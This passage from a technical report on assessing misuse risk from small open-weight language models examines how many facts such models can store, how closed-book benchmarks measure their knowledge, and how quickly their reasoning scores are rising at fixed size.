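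It is less clear whether trained models make this saving. Lu and colleagues taught models the same facts in both directions, from company to registration number and from number to company. The models needed as much room as they did for two unrelated sets of facts. They also saved no space on facts they could have calculated, such as the difference in longitude between two companies. They saved space only when the related facts had the same form, such as a company's type and the code for that type.

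Basareh and colleagues found that, from 360 facts upwards, collections with certain regularities needed a narrower network than random facts did. These collections contained relations that run both ways, as "sibling of" does, or relations that follow from two others, as "grandmother of" follows from "mother of" and "parent of". The difference disappeared when Basareh and colleagues adjusted only two of the training settings, as they say earlier researchers had done, so models may often miss a regularity that better training would let them use.

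Both groups tested whether models could give the implied facts directly. A model that reasons step by step before answering can instead recall two stored facts and combine them. When judging misuse risk, it is safer to assume that a model that reasons well can answer more questions about a field than its stored facts alone would cover.

### One specialist field in a small model

Suppose a specialist field consists of a million independent facts and each carries 20 bits, enough to pick out one answer from about a million. Both numbers are assumptions, though 20 bits is about twice the average for an attribute in the invented biographies. The field then needs 20 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters can hold 8 billion bits, so the field would take up 0.25 per cent of its capacity. The table repeats the calculation with less favourable figures.

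| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Room in a 4-billion-parameter model | Share the field would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, at 16 or 8 bits per parameter | 2 | 8 billion bits | 0.25% |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 4 billion bits | 0.5% |
| 1,000 exposures, then quantization to 4 bits | 0.7 | 2.8 billion bits | About 0.7% |
| Lu and colleagues' Wikidata estimate | Counted in facts | 60 million facts | About 1.7% |
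| 100 exposures, with seven-eighths junk | About 0.05 | 200 million bits | About 10% |

The Wikidata row is a useful check because it does not depend on the assumed 20 bits per fact. It is based on real facts and includes the bits a model needs to tell one subject from another, yet the field still takes up less than 2 per cent of the model's capacity. Allowing 100 bits per fact instead of 20 raises the share in the top row to 1.25 per cent. The share looks large only when the training data is heavily diluted with junk.

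At 20 bits each, Wikidata's 15 billion facts come to 300 billion bits, more than 37 times what the 4-billion-parameter model could hold at best. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into a model of 7 billion parameters but perhaps not into one of 4 billion. A small model therefore has to leave out much of what people know, but we can't tell from these estimates which subjects it must leave out.

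The argument that small size is itself a safeguard is weak because size limits how much a model can store in total, not how much it can store on each subject. A biological weapon may well require more specialist knowledge than most other hazards, but that knowledge may still be a small fraction of what 4 billion parameters can hold.

### Competition from the rest of the training text

A model with enough capacity to store a field's facts will not necessarily learn them. Developers train general-purpose models mostly on web pages, which are far messier than invented biographies and have little to do with any one specialist field. Training might fill all of the model's capacity with other information.

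Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested this by training a model of 70 million parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies of 320,000 people. The model learned almost nothing about these people when the biographies made up a quarter of the text or less, and it improved steadily only once they made up more than 30 per cent. Lack of capacity can't be the reason, because at 48 bits a person the biographies contain about 15 million bits, roughly a ninth of what a model of that size can store under the 2-bit rule. With the share at 20 per cent, the model still remembered almost none of the biographies even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

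This is a much worse result than in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk, where useful text made up only 12.5 per cent of the total and 1,000 exposures recovered most of the loss. The difference is probably that a model can learn hardly anything from one-off facts about random people, so they slow its training without taking up much capacity, whereas web text is full of patterns that it can keep learning. Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, in which capacity goes to whatever most improves prediction of the text as a whole. A fact that appears too rarely is not stored, even when the model could have stored it.

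How often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it depends on the model's size. In the experiments, this minimum frequency was inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power of about 1.15, so a fact would have to appear about 14 times as often for a model one-tenth the size to learn it. In a specialist field, a smaller model therefore fails to store facts that a larger one would keep.

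Extrapolating that relationship from 70 million parameters to 4 billion gives a very rough estimate of what a laptop model would need. The necessary frequency falls about a hundredfold, so the 320,000 biographies, which contain 1.6 million facts, would have to make up around 0.3 per cent of the training text instead of 30 per cent. That is still a large share. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1 per cent of the text for OLMo 2, a recent family of models. A general-purpose model of 4 billion parameters is therefore unlikely to know every fact in a field of a million facts, although it could easily store that many.

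A small model will know the parts of a subject that its training text repeats. The basics of a science appear in textbooks, encyclopedias, lecture notes and exam questions, but a result from two specialist papers may appear nowhere else. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this from asking released models for scholarly references. The papers that a model of 8 billion parameters recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for a model of 405 billion. For biological weapons, a small general-purpose model is therefore likely to know the biology that universities teach but lack many of the rare facts.

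A model can learn more facts about a subject when its training text is chosen with that subject in mind. Gu and colleagues trained a model of 410 million parameters on a mixture that included 1.28 million biographies, and it learned almost none of them. After they removed three-quarters of the people so that the rest appeared more often, its accuracy on the original collection rose to 23.5 per cent, close to the new maximum of 25 per cent. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) selected Wikipedia text to limit the number of facts and even out how often each appeared. A model of 110 million parameters then learned 1.3 times as many facts about named people and things as it did with ordinary training, matching a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset.

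Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can continue training it on text about a single subject. Gu and colleagues also got large gains by continuing the training of existing models. A developer can instead reduce what a model stores about a field by filtering that field out of the training data before release. Two models with 4 billion parameters could therefore store very different amounts about the same field. Outsiders rarely know how often each fact appeared in training, which is the figure they would need to tell the two models apart. Smith and colleagues could not see the training text of any of the 38 models they tested, so they estimated a topic's frequency from the number of scholarly works about it.

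## Measuring how much a particular model knows

Without access to the training text, the practical way to find out what a model has stored is a closed-book test. Several ready-made tests exist, and they differ mainly in how obscure their questions are and how they score wrong answers.

### Choosing a closed-book test

SimpleQA, from OpenAI, is the usual starting point. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced it as a set of 4,326 questions on subjects from science and history to television, each with a short answer that is easy to mark. OpenAI made the questions hard because models were already scoring near the top on older sets such as TriviaQA. The leading models of 2024 got fewer than half of the SimpleQA questions right. Some of OpenAI's reference answers were wrong and the selection of questions was unbalanced, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut the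 set to 1,000 cleaned-up questions.

FACTS Parametric, one of the tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), includes only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Nearly every developer trains on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer probably means that the fact was in the model's training data but the model didn't retain it.

A test's difficulty has to suit the size of the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares two of the company's models, V4-Flash with 284 billion parameters and V4-Pro with 1,600 billion. Before post-training, they scored 82.8 and 85.6 per cent on TriviaQA, which is too easy to separate them clearly. On FACTS Parametric they scored 33.9 and 62.6. Conversely, if nearly all of a test's questions are too hard for small models, two that know quite different amounts will both score close to zero.

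Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 questions that are closer to professional work. They cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities, and science and engineering, and are meant to be hard enough that only an expert in the field would know the answer. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. If c is the number of correct answers, p the number that are only partly correct, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of questions the model declined to answer, then

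accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers a model gave as a share of all the questions it didn't answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5, at high effort, had an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. It was therefore wrong on about 49 per cent of all the questions, which gives an index of about −10. Anthropic's smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16 per cent, but its hallucination rate was 26 per cent, which gives it a better index of about −6.

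Accuracy is the figure to use for assessing what a model has stored. The hallucination rate is worth recording separately, because a novice can't tell an invented specialist fact from a real one and may be misled by a model that often produces false ones.

The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Even so, the highest accuracy is now 68 per cent, from Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 39 per cent on the original questions in 2025. This increase is weak evidence about small models, because the leading models are closed and their developers don't disclose their sizes, so outsiders can't tell whether they store more facts per parameter or just have more parameters.

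Published questions can also end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answers will score well without knowing much else about the subject. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues released only a tenth of their questions. So far there is no sign of a leak. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

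### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li designed Incompressible Knowledge Probes, released in April 2026 and substantially revised since, to work on models of any size. It has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers. Li sorted the questions using six reference models, ranging from one with 500 million parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's reference model answered it correctly and the next weaker one did not. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six answered correctly. Li discarded questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, since they were usually ambiguous.

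A language model wrote most of the easy questions. It could only write questions about facts it had stored, so Li took the hard ones from Wikidata and computer science publication records. Each computer science question gives a researcher's name, and the model being tested must give the person's field plus one paper, system, institution or co-author. A model that gives only the field gets half a mark.

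The table shows an example from each tier and the scores of two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 4B (4 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B (397 billion).

| Tier | Size at which models start to answer | Example | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.5 billion | What is the capital of Norway? | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.5 to 7 billion | Who composed the Enigma Variations? | 79% | 99% |
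| 3 | 7 to 32 billion | In what year was Hunan Normal University founded? | 26% | 92% |
| 4 | 32 to 235 billion | In what year was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? | 7% | 82% |
| 5 | 235 to 1,000 billion | In what year was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? | 6% | 49% |
| 6 | 1,000 to 10,000 billion | In what year was Museu da Misericórdia founded? | 3% | 17% |
| 7 | Over 10,000 billion | In what country is the mountain Tadekho Hill? | 13% | 15% |
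| Average | | | 33.0% | 64.7% |

A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores, with nothing deducted for wrong answers. Li plotted this score against size for 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1,600 billion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀ N

The score is a percentage, and N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points. Size accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

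For a model with 4 billion parameters, log₁₀ N is 0.60 and the line predicts 33.8 per cent. For one with 400 billion, log₁₀ N is 2.60 and the line predicts 65.6 per cent. A hundredfold increase in size therefore raises the prediction by about 32 percentage points. Gemma and Qwen are both within one percentage point of the line.

The loss behind that average is uneven across tiers. The two models are almost level in the first tier and 75 points apart in the fourth, as one would expect from the training experiments with invented biographies.

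### How closely knowledge follows size

Although size predicts knowledge well, an assessor still needs to test each model, because models of similar size differ a good deal. In Li's results, Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral, scored 45.9 per cent, while Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 34.0. On the fitted line, a gap of 12 points corresponds to a more than fivefold difference in size. Some of the gap between these two models reflects differences in training data, and some reflects how readily each model guesses.

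Li found that total size predicts the scores of mixture-of-experts models better than active size does. Across 41 such models, total size accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in scores and active size for 41 per cent. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters in total and uses about 4 billion for each word, scored 45.2 per cent. The fitted line predicts 46.7 per cent for a model with 26 billion parameters and 33.8 per cent for one with 4 billion.

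Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. With size held fixed, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.33 points, so the rise is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If stored facts had increased as fast as capability density, scores would have risen by about 1.29 points a month.

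SimpleQA gives a similar result, though on only ten models. At fixed size, their scores rose by 0.03 points a month.

The data are consistent with slow progress. A rise of 0.33 points a month, the top of the interval, would add 4 points a year, about what a model gains from having 1.8 times as many parameters. But the results show nothing like the rapid gains on reasoning benchmarks. An assessor can treat a two-year-old measurement of what 4-billion-parameter models know as roughly current, but it would be a serious mistake to do the same with a measurement of how well they reason.

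### A scoring error, and the results that survived it

The April version of the paper attracted attention because Li also used the fitted line to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. Li estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers reran the published code and found that estimates like this one depended heavily on a scoring error.

At that time, a model lost one point for each wrong answer. Suppose a small model guesses at all 200 questions in a hard tier and gets 10 right. Its score for the tier should be (10 − 190) / 200, or −0.9. According to the paper, negative scores like this would stand, but the code changed them to zero. This raised the scores of small models most, because they guess a lot. The line became flatter as a result, so it reached the score of a leading model much further to the right.

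The two researchers also identified 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Most of these asked about a researcher who shared a name with another. Others asked about places with common names, and one asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh, where newer surveys had changed the answer.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 41 trillion to 4.7 trillion. The researchers took these drops as evidence that the method was too sensitive to scoring choices, and didn't claim that the new figures were right. Their 90 per cent range for GPT-5.5 was about 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Removing the floor at zero also made the fit worse, lowering R² from 0.917 to 0.815.

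The time result held when the researchers allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out the versions that generate reasoning before answering, and scored the models with and without the floor. Knowledge at fixed size never changed by more than 0.4 points a month.

The researchers were more cautious about mixture-of-experts models. Most of those in the sample had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range makes any relationship look weaker. Estimates of total size were still more accurate, typically off by a factor of 1.49 against 1.69 for active size, but that advantage is much smaller than the R² figures suggest.

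The paper's author accepted the criticisms and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before release. In the reply, the author gave estimates of GPT-5.5's size under 12 combinations of scoring rules and model samples, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

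The figures in the previous two subsections come from the revised paper, in which Li deducts nothing for wrong answers. No score can therefore be negative, so the floor has no effect. Li also removed 89 faulty questions, which raised R² from 0.900 to 0.910. This suggests that the faulty questions had been adding noise rather than creating the pattern. The estimate for GPT-5.5 now ranges from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

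None of this matters much for an open-weight model, because its size is public. The assessor needs to predict the model's knowledge from its size. The relationship between the two held up, as did the finding that it has hardly changed since 2023.

### Refusals and guesses

A closed-book score depends on both what a model has stored and how it behaves when it is unsure. Li's scoring gives zero for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 per cent. In the fifth tier, the older model declined to answer 15 per cent of the questions and the newer one declined 85 per cent. Li thinks most of the drop comes from this caution rather than from lost knowledge, although the scores alone can't prove it.

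The same thing can happen with small models. Nemotron Nano 9B v2 did unusually well on the index that Jackson and colleagues use, beating some larger models, yet its score on Li's questions is about what the line predicts for a model half its size. These results are compatible because the index, unlike Li's score, rewards a model for answering that it doesn't know.

If a model often declines to answer, its score is best treated as a minimum estimate of what it knows. A little more training could make an open-weight model answer more often without teaching it any new facts. Reporting wrong answers and refusals separately helps, as does rerunning the test with an instruction to always give a best guess.

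Guessing has the opposite effect, making a model seem to know more than it does. When Google's smaller Gemma models fail to give a correct answer in the three hardest tiers, they give a wrong one rather than "I don't know" 89 to 97 per cent of the time. This probably explains why Gemma 3 4B appears to do better in the seventh tier than in the fourth. SmolLM2-360M, which has 362 million parameters, got 18 per cent in the seventh tier, the same as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which is more than 4,000 times its size. This doesn't show that SmolLM2-360M knows as many obscure facts. A model can often guess which country a mountain is in from its name, and Li adds that about nine questions in that tier are too easy to belong there.

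A penalty for wrong answers would discourage guessing, but any choice of penalty favors some models over others. When Li raised the deduction from zero to two points, the estimated size of the cautious Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 538 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion, while that of GPT-4.1, which guesses freely, fell from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. For a small model, the second and third tiers are safer to rely on, because right answers there are common enough to distinguish from lucky guesses.

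### Thinking before answering

Many models can now write out their working before they answer, a mode that developers call thinking. Thinking can raise scores even on questions that leave nothing to work out, such as the year a bridge opened. Li compared 30 models with thinking on and off, and 18 scored higher with it on. The average change was a gain of 2.3 points, with individual results ranging from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3. The benefit was greatest in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh. This is what one would expect if thinking helped models to reach facts they had stored but could not supply facts they lacked.

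In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave three models up to 100 attempts at each question, with thinking on and off, and counted the questions each model got right at least once. Thinking raised the count for every model, and nearly doubled it on SimpleQA Verified for Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three. The gain does not seem to come from breaking questions into steps, because 90 per cent of the questions need only one step and the more complicated ones showed no larger gain.

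Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation, regardless of what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified still rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent. Longer filler helped up to a point, then accuracy fell.

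The rest comes from recalling related facts. A model asked when a bridge opened might first recall who designed it and what else that engineer built, which makes the year easier to recall. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with thinking turned off. This short list recovered most of the improvement. When the reasoning contained invented facts, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

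A quick test with thinking off can therefore underestimate what a model has stored, and the shortfall may be larger for weaker models. This is an extrapolation, since Qwen3-32B is still several times too big to count as small. An assessor should turn thinking on and allow several attempts. But the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in 100 attempts is an upper limit on its usefulness, because someone who doesn't already know the answer can't easily pick the right one out of 100.

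### Two sizes of the same model

When models come from different developers, differences in their scores can reflect data and training as well as size. DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro allow a more controlled comparison. They share most of their design and had similar training on almost the same amount of text, about 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many parameters. The table gives their scores after post-training, taken from *DeepSeek-V4*.

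| Test | V4-Flash, no thinking | V4-Flash, maximum thinking | V4-Pro, no thinking | V4-Pro, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (stored facts) | 23.1% | 34.1% | 45.0% | 57.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.2% | 88.1% | 72.9% | 90.1% |
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 94.8% | 31.7% | 95.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 55.2% | 91.6% | 56.8% | 93.5% |

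With maximum thinking, V4-Flash scores within about two points of the larger V4-Pro in science, mathematics and programming, but almost 24 points lower on stored facts. Thinking adds 11 points to V4-Flash's factual score, which still leaves it 11 points below V4-Pro without thinking. DeepSeek attributes the knowledge gap to the number of parameters. Both models are enormous by laptop standards, but Li's fitted line shows the same pattern at every size.

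On Li's own questions, however, V4-Flash scored 74.8 per cent without thinking and V4-Pro only 60.1. With thinking, V4-Pro led by 77.3 to 73.0. V4-Pro showed no such collapse in DeepSeek's tests when thinking was off, so the 60.1 probably has more to do with how it responded to Li's prompts than with missing facts. An assessor who had run only Li's test with thinking off would have ranked the two models the wrong way round. Running two different closed-book tests, each with thinking on and off, helps prevent this mistake and takes little extra work.

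V4-Flash also complicates the claim that newer models know no more than older ones of the same size. Before post-training, it slightly outscored the older DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, more than twice as many. The scores were 30.1 to 28.3 per cent on SimpleQA Verified and 33.9 to 27.1 per cent on FACTS Parametric. DeepSeek credits better data and changes to the design and training. Li's time test gives an average near zero over 100 models, so individual models could still know much more than their size predicts, which only testing them would reveal.

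### General trivia and specialist subjects

All these tests sample general knowledge, and their main limitation is that none was built to measure knowledge of hazardous subjects. SimpleQA includes questions about television programmes. In Li's three hardest tiers, 43 per cent of the questions are about computer scientists, and many of the others ask when or where something was founded. Jackson and colleagues cover health and science, but chose their topics for economic importance.

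A model's overall score is a poor guide to its knowledge of any one field. xAI's Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall in Jackson and colleagues' test but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Li's models recognised 57 per cent of researchers in information retrieval (the study of search) and 18 per cent of those in computer architecture, although the samples were small, at 7 and 32 people.

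Models learn some facts about a subject much more easily than others. For the best-known places and institutions in Li's test, models gave the right name 73 per cent of the time but the right founding year only 47 per cent of the time. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them give the year it opened. As in the training experiments, learning a fact seems to depend on how often the text states it, not on how prominent the subject is.

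All these tests also ask for a name, a date or a number, while a person attempting something difficult needs long, connected explanations. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* leaves open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also gives accurate long ones.

Gemma 3 4B scored 7 per cent on fourth-tier questions, such as the founding year of a state park in Massachusetts. That would be reassuring if the rare facts behind a biological weapon were equally obscure, but nobody has published where those facts fall on Li's scale. To find out what a small model knows about a hazardous field, an assessor needs closed-book questions from that field, written with specialists and kept private. Sorting those questions by which reference models can answer them, as Li does, would show how far into the specialist literature the model's knowledge extends.

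## Measuring how much reasoning fits into fewer parameters

Reasoning scores go out of date within months, unlike closed-book scores, so an assessor needs to know how fast they are rising and how much of the rise reflects real ability.

### Calculating capability density

Capability density measures how much ability a developer has fitted into a model of a given size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, start with a family of reference models that share one design and one source of training data. They work out how big a reference model would have to be to match another model's benchmark score, then divide by that other model's actual size:

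density = size of the matching reference model / actual size

Suppose reference models score 40 per cent at 8 billion parameters, 50 per cent at 16 billion and 60 per cent at 32 billion. A newer model with 4 billion parameters that scores 60 per cent has a density of 32 / 4, or 8.

Nobody actually trained a 32-billion-parameter reference model. The real ones had between 5 million and about 800 million parameters, and most models that small do no better than guessing on these benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues therefore needed two steps. They first measured each model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to a correct worked answer, which can improve while the score is still at guessing level. The formula they fitted was

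loss = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are constants. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a benchmark score, using well-trained models with up to 4 billion parameters. The curve also predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions. To find a model's density, they work backwards from its score to a loss, and from the loss to the N that would produce it after training on 1 trillion tokens.

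Xiao and colleagues measured the density of 29 open models released since February 2023, using five benchmarks of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Meta's Llama-1, the oldest, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The highest density doubled roughly every 3.3 months, a trend they named the Densing Law. The later journal version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and reports a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

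Doubling every 3.5 months multiplies density by about 11 in a year. If the trend continued, 4-billion-parameter models could go from matching a 32-billion-parameter reference model to matching one of about 340 billion parameters in a year. The law describes only the densest model available at each date, and most models are less dense. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, was one of the best open models of its time but not the densest. Shrinking a large model by removing parts of it, or by training a smaller one to imitate it, usually lowered the density.

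Benjamin and Lawrence, who found the scoring error in Li's paper, are sceptical of the Densing Law. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), they object that the reference models were tiny and that the comparison ignores obvious confounding factors. The reference models' size matters because a 9-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 supposedly matches a reference model of 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest one in the experiment. An error in the constant a would change every density by the same factor without affecting the doubling time, but an error in α would change the doubling time too. The Densing Law work also came from Tsinghua and ModelBest, which developed MiniCPM-3-4B, and the reference models used that model's training data.

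Benjamin and Lawrence also ask whether developers have just been using more computing power to train small models. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth to more and better data, with training sets increasing from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama-1 to 15 trillion for Llama-3. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, compared with 11-fold for parameters. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so both figures could be right if developers used about four times as much text per model each year. This reconciliation is only rough because the two estimates come from different data. The source of the gains hardly matters for misuse, because anyone who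 downloads the model benefits from its training without paying for it.

### Which scores rise when size stays fixed

Li used a different method, which needs no reference models: collecting the scores that developers had published for open-weight models and modeling them as a function of model size and release date. The fit shows how many points scores on each benchmark rose per month among models of the same size.

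| Benchmark | Main content | Models | Variation that size alone accounts for | Points per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 52% | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 25 | 69% | +0.82 |
| MMLU | School and university subjects | 30 | 71% | +0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 90% | +0.03 |

At 2 points a month, a new 33-billion-parameter model would score about 24 points higher on GPQA-Diamond than one released a year earlier. SimpleQA scores barely changed, consistent with the flat trend in factual recall on Li's own questions. Scores rose fastest on the benchmark that Li considers most dependent on reasoning.

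The samples are small, and the table has no confidence intervals. Developers also choose which results to publish, and most of these scores are for medium-sized and large models, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a 4-billion-parameter model gains exactly 2 points a month. MMLU scores might be rising more slowly partly because the leading models are already close to full marks.

Thinking before answering probably accounts for some of the rise on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek's V4-Flash gained 17 points on that benchmark with thinking turned on, without changing size, and few models in 2023 could think this way. Density counts only parameters, so it doesn't distinguish a model that answers immediately from one that first writes thousands of words of working. Xiao and colleagues suggest measuring computation instead. That would be a fairer measure of efficiency, but a person running a model on a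 laptop can leave it working overnight.

### Dividing a training budget between size and text

Comparisons between released models can't establish why reasoning and recall follow different trends. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test by training their own models, with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters. Within each of nine computing budgets, they varied the balance between model size and the amount of training text. At the smallest budget, for example, a model with 100 million parameters could train on about 10 billion tokens, but one with 200 million on only 5 billion.

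For each budget, Roberts and colleagues looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss on the correct answers. They drew their conclusions from nine datasets of knowledge questions and programming tasks, then checked them on ten others. The best model for knowledge questions was larger, and trained on less text, than the best model for code.

The training mix might have caused this difference, because about 58 per cent of the text was rich in facts and only 20 per cent was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore trained more models at the smallest budget, varying the share of factual text from 22 to 85 per cent and the share of code from about 11 to over 80 per cent. Raising the share of either kind of text increased the best model size for the corresponding skill. At equal shares, the best model size was still larger for knowledge questions than for code. The two sizes matched only when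 the mix contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

The experiment provides limited evidence about reasoning because Roberts and colleagues could vary the mix only at the smallest budget, and they used code as a stand-in for reasoning in general. The best model size for a fixed budget is also different from the smallest size that can do a task, so the results don't show that a small model can program as well as a large one. They do suggest that training a small model on a very large amount of text will improve its programming more than its factual recall.

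Roberts and colleagues suggest that knowledge is harder to compress than code. Li gives a similar explanation, based on the difference between a reusable rule and a one-off fact. For example, there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, but a child who knows the 100 sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying can do all of them, and longer sums too. More practice at addition improves the same procedure, whereas learning the founding years of another thousand museums doesn't help the child work out when the next one was founded.

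Programming also involves some arbitrary facts, such as the names of commands in each language. The gap between knowledge and code was wider when Roberts and colleagues counted only tests in Python, a very common language. Models with more parameters did better on tests that included less common languages. The researchers suspect that models this small have trouble compressing languages that are rare in their training data, but did not design the experiment to test that.

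If procedures take up less room, the freed space could hold more facts. Li divides a model's parameters into those for facts, procedures and language, and argues that better training makes the procedure and language parameters more efficient. But the flat trend in factual knowledge suggests that little of the freed space has gone to rare facts. The space may have gone to more procedures, or to facts that Li's questions don't cover.

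### What small models can do now

Nanbeige4.1-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, is one of the clearest examples of the trend. The table gives the percentage scores that Yang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Nanbeige4.1-3B* for the model, its predecessor of the same size, and two older, larger models from Alibaba.

| Test | Nanbeige4-3B-2511 | Nanbeige4.1-3B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B |
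|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 46.0 | 76.9 | 55.7 | 68.7 |
| AIME 2026 I (competition mathematics) | 84.1 | 87.4 | 75.8 | 89.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 82.2 | 83.8 | 68.4 | 77.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (expert questions) | 11.0 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 13.7 |
| Tau2-Bench (using tools over several steps) | 41.8 | 48.6 | 45.3 | 57.4 |

Nanbeige4.1-3B beats Qwen3-32B on all five tests with less than a tenth of the parameters. It also beats the 80-billion-parameter model in programming and science, but is slightly behind it in mathematics and well behind in tool use. Xiao and colleagues define density relative to a set of reference models that doesn't include Qwen3-32B, so dividing 32 by 3 would not give Nanbeige4.1-3B's density. They also left post-trained models out of their calculation, partly because the worked examples in post-training can resemble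 the test questions.

The model's large gain in programming over its predecessor came from post-training, with no increase in size. Including more code and harder problems in the worked examples raised its LiveCodeBench score from 45.5 to 62.0 per cent. Yang and colleagues then rewarded the model for responses that people would prefer and for programs that passed their tests. A program that passed every test could earn a further reward for using an efficient method. After this training, the score was 76.9 per cent.

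Other people can do the same kind of training on an open-weight model, so its scores at release are a minimum estimate of how well it might eventually reason. An assessor can get a better estimate by looking at what others have achieved with models of the same size.

VibeThinker-3B scored 11 points below the much larger DeepSeek R1 0528 on GPQA-Diamond. Nanbeige4.1-3B, which is the same size as VibeThinker, scored 83.8, apparently on the same questions, which would put it almost 3 points ahead of R1. Most of VibeThinker's shortfall was therefore probably due to its training rather than a lack of room for scientific facts.

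Newer releases continue the trend, though few come with such detailed comparisons. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B has 15 billion parameters in total, too many to count as small here, but uses only 2.77 billion for each token. It scores 11 on a broad index of model ability, compared with 6 for Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026). K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B, which has 2.4 times as many total parameters as MiniCPM5, scores 14, so more parameters can still bring higher scores, even among efficient models. MiniCPM5 also generates a lot of text, averaging 84,000 tokens and about ten minutes per task.

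In October 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B, which it built by post-training one of Google's Gemma 4 models. NVIDIA reports about 40 per cent higher average quality than its previous 4-billion-parameter model on tests for conversational assistants. It compared the model with an older one rather than a larger one, and the tests cover a narrow kind of work. The model can run in about 4 gigabytes of memory, which is less than an ordinary laptop has.

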